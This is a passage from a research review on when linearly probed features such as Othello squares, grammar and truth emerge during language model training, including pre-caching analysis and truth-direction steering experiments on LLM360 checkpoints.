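Assigning a feature to one of these components requires training the model twice. After the first run, the researchers fit a linear probe for the feature. They then repeat the run exactly, with the same starting weights and order of data, and at every step they calculate how much each component moves the probe's output toward its final value. They measure the distance to that value as half the squared difference, so if the final output is 2 and the current one is 1, the distance is 0.5. Suppose the direct part of the next step would raise the output by 0.1, the shared part would raise it by 0.05, and the pre-cached part would lower it by 0.02. These parts would reduce the distance by about 0.1, 0.05 and −0.02. Adding up these contributions over the whole run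 gives each component's influence on the feature.

In a test on Othello, a square counted as useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal next moves. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each component's influence.

| Component | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
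| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct component made no clear contribution, but the other two did, which explains why a probe can also recover those squares, though less accurately. The largest contribution came from shared weights, because a square that doesn't matter now matters at other points in other games. These figures come from a single training run and cover the 16 central squares.

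Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer language models on short children's stories. They probed for parts of speech, for grammatical relations such as subject and object, and for a token's position in its story. They also trained "myopic" models, in which no gradient passes from a later prediction back to an earlier position, so pre-caching can't occur.

The myopic models had a much higher loss than the normal models, 3.29 compared with 2.53. If the logarithms are natural, their typical probability for the correct token was roughly half as high. Yet probes for grammar did about as well on them as on the normal models, and in the normal models direct influence on the grammar features was much larger than pre-cached influence. Pre-caching did contribute to the feature for position in the story, which depends on more than the local wording, but only from a certain point in training.

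That delay suggests another reason for local features to come first. A feature that helps predict the next token receives a training signal from the start, but a pre-cached feature receives one only after the model has learned to read the activation through attention at a later position. Rofin and colleagues did not test this explanation, and one feature in a tiny model is weak evidence for it.

Repeating a training run is too expensive for a large model, so the researchers used an approximation for Gemma 2 2B. They deleted one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time and divided the deletion's effect on later predictions by its effect on the next prediction. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes of this ratio. The ratio describes only the finished model, so it can't show how a feature arose.

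Their framework also helps explain a result from the one-layer model of Ravfogel and colleagues. A probe can already detect at the first attribute whether the first pair is true, although knowing this doesn't help predict the next token, which is a random subject. No later position can read the output of the model's only layer, which rules out pre-caching. The likely source is shared weights, since checking the first pair is useful one token later, when the model has to predict the second attribute.

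### Truth at successive checkpoints

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied truth in a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, from the LLM360 project. They trained a separate linear probe on each of the model's 32 layers, at each of 360 checkpoints, to tell truthful from untruthful text. For this they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of which invite common misconceptions. Accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated for the rest of it, and was highest in the middle layers.

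Truth was therefore linearly decodable in this model long before training ended. But in Pythia-6.9B, the truth probe of Ravfogel and colleagues was still improving slowly at the last checkpoint, and in their small models truth became separable only well after the models had memorized the facts. The tests may explain this difference. Qian and colleagues divided the examples at random, so their probes, like the LLaMA-7B probes of Li and colleagues, may have learned how misconceptions are typically worded. They also did not report how many of the relevant facts each checkpoint knew, so it is impossible to tell whether truth became decodable after the model learned the facts or at the same time.

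A second experiment suggests that the direction they found is fairly stable. They took the mass-mean direction from the checkpoint halfway through training and added it to the activations of AmberChat, the chat model that LLM360 built from the fully trained model. They scored AmberChat's answers by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
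| AmberChat | 0.373 |
| AmberChat, fully fine-tuned on truthful answers | 0.406 |
| AmberChat, steered with its own direction | 0.662 |
| AmberChat, steered with the halfway direction | 0.684 |

The direction taken halfway through pretraining worked at least as well as the chat model's own, even though the model still had half of pretraining and all of its chat training ahead. This fits the slow rotation that Ge and colleagues saw in Pythia after step 1,000. Using the halfway direction lowered the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions that test general knowledge, from 0.366 to 0.336.

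Qian and colleagues did not probe for places or dates, but another of their probes detected a surface feature, whether the case of 5% of a sentence's letters had been randomly changed. Its accuracy also rose early and then fluctuated. They did not compare when the two probes began to succeed, which is needed to test the claim about local features.
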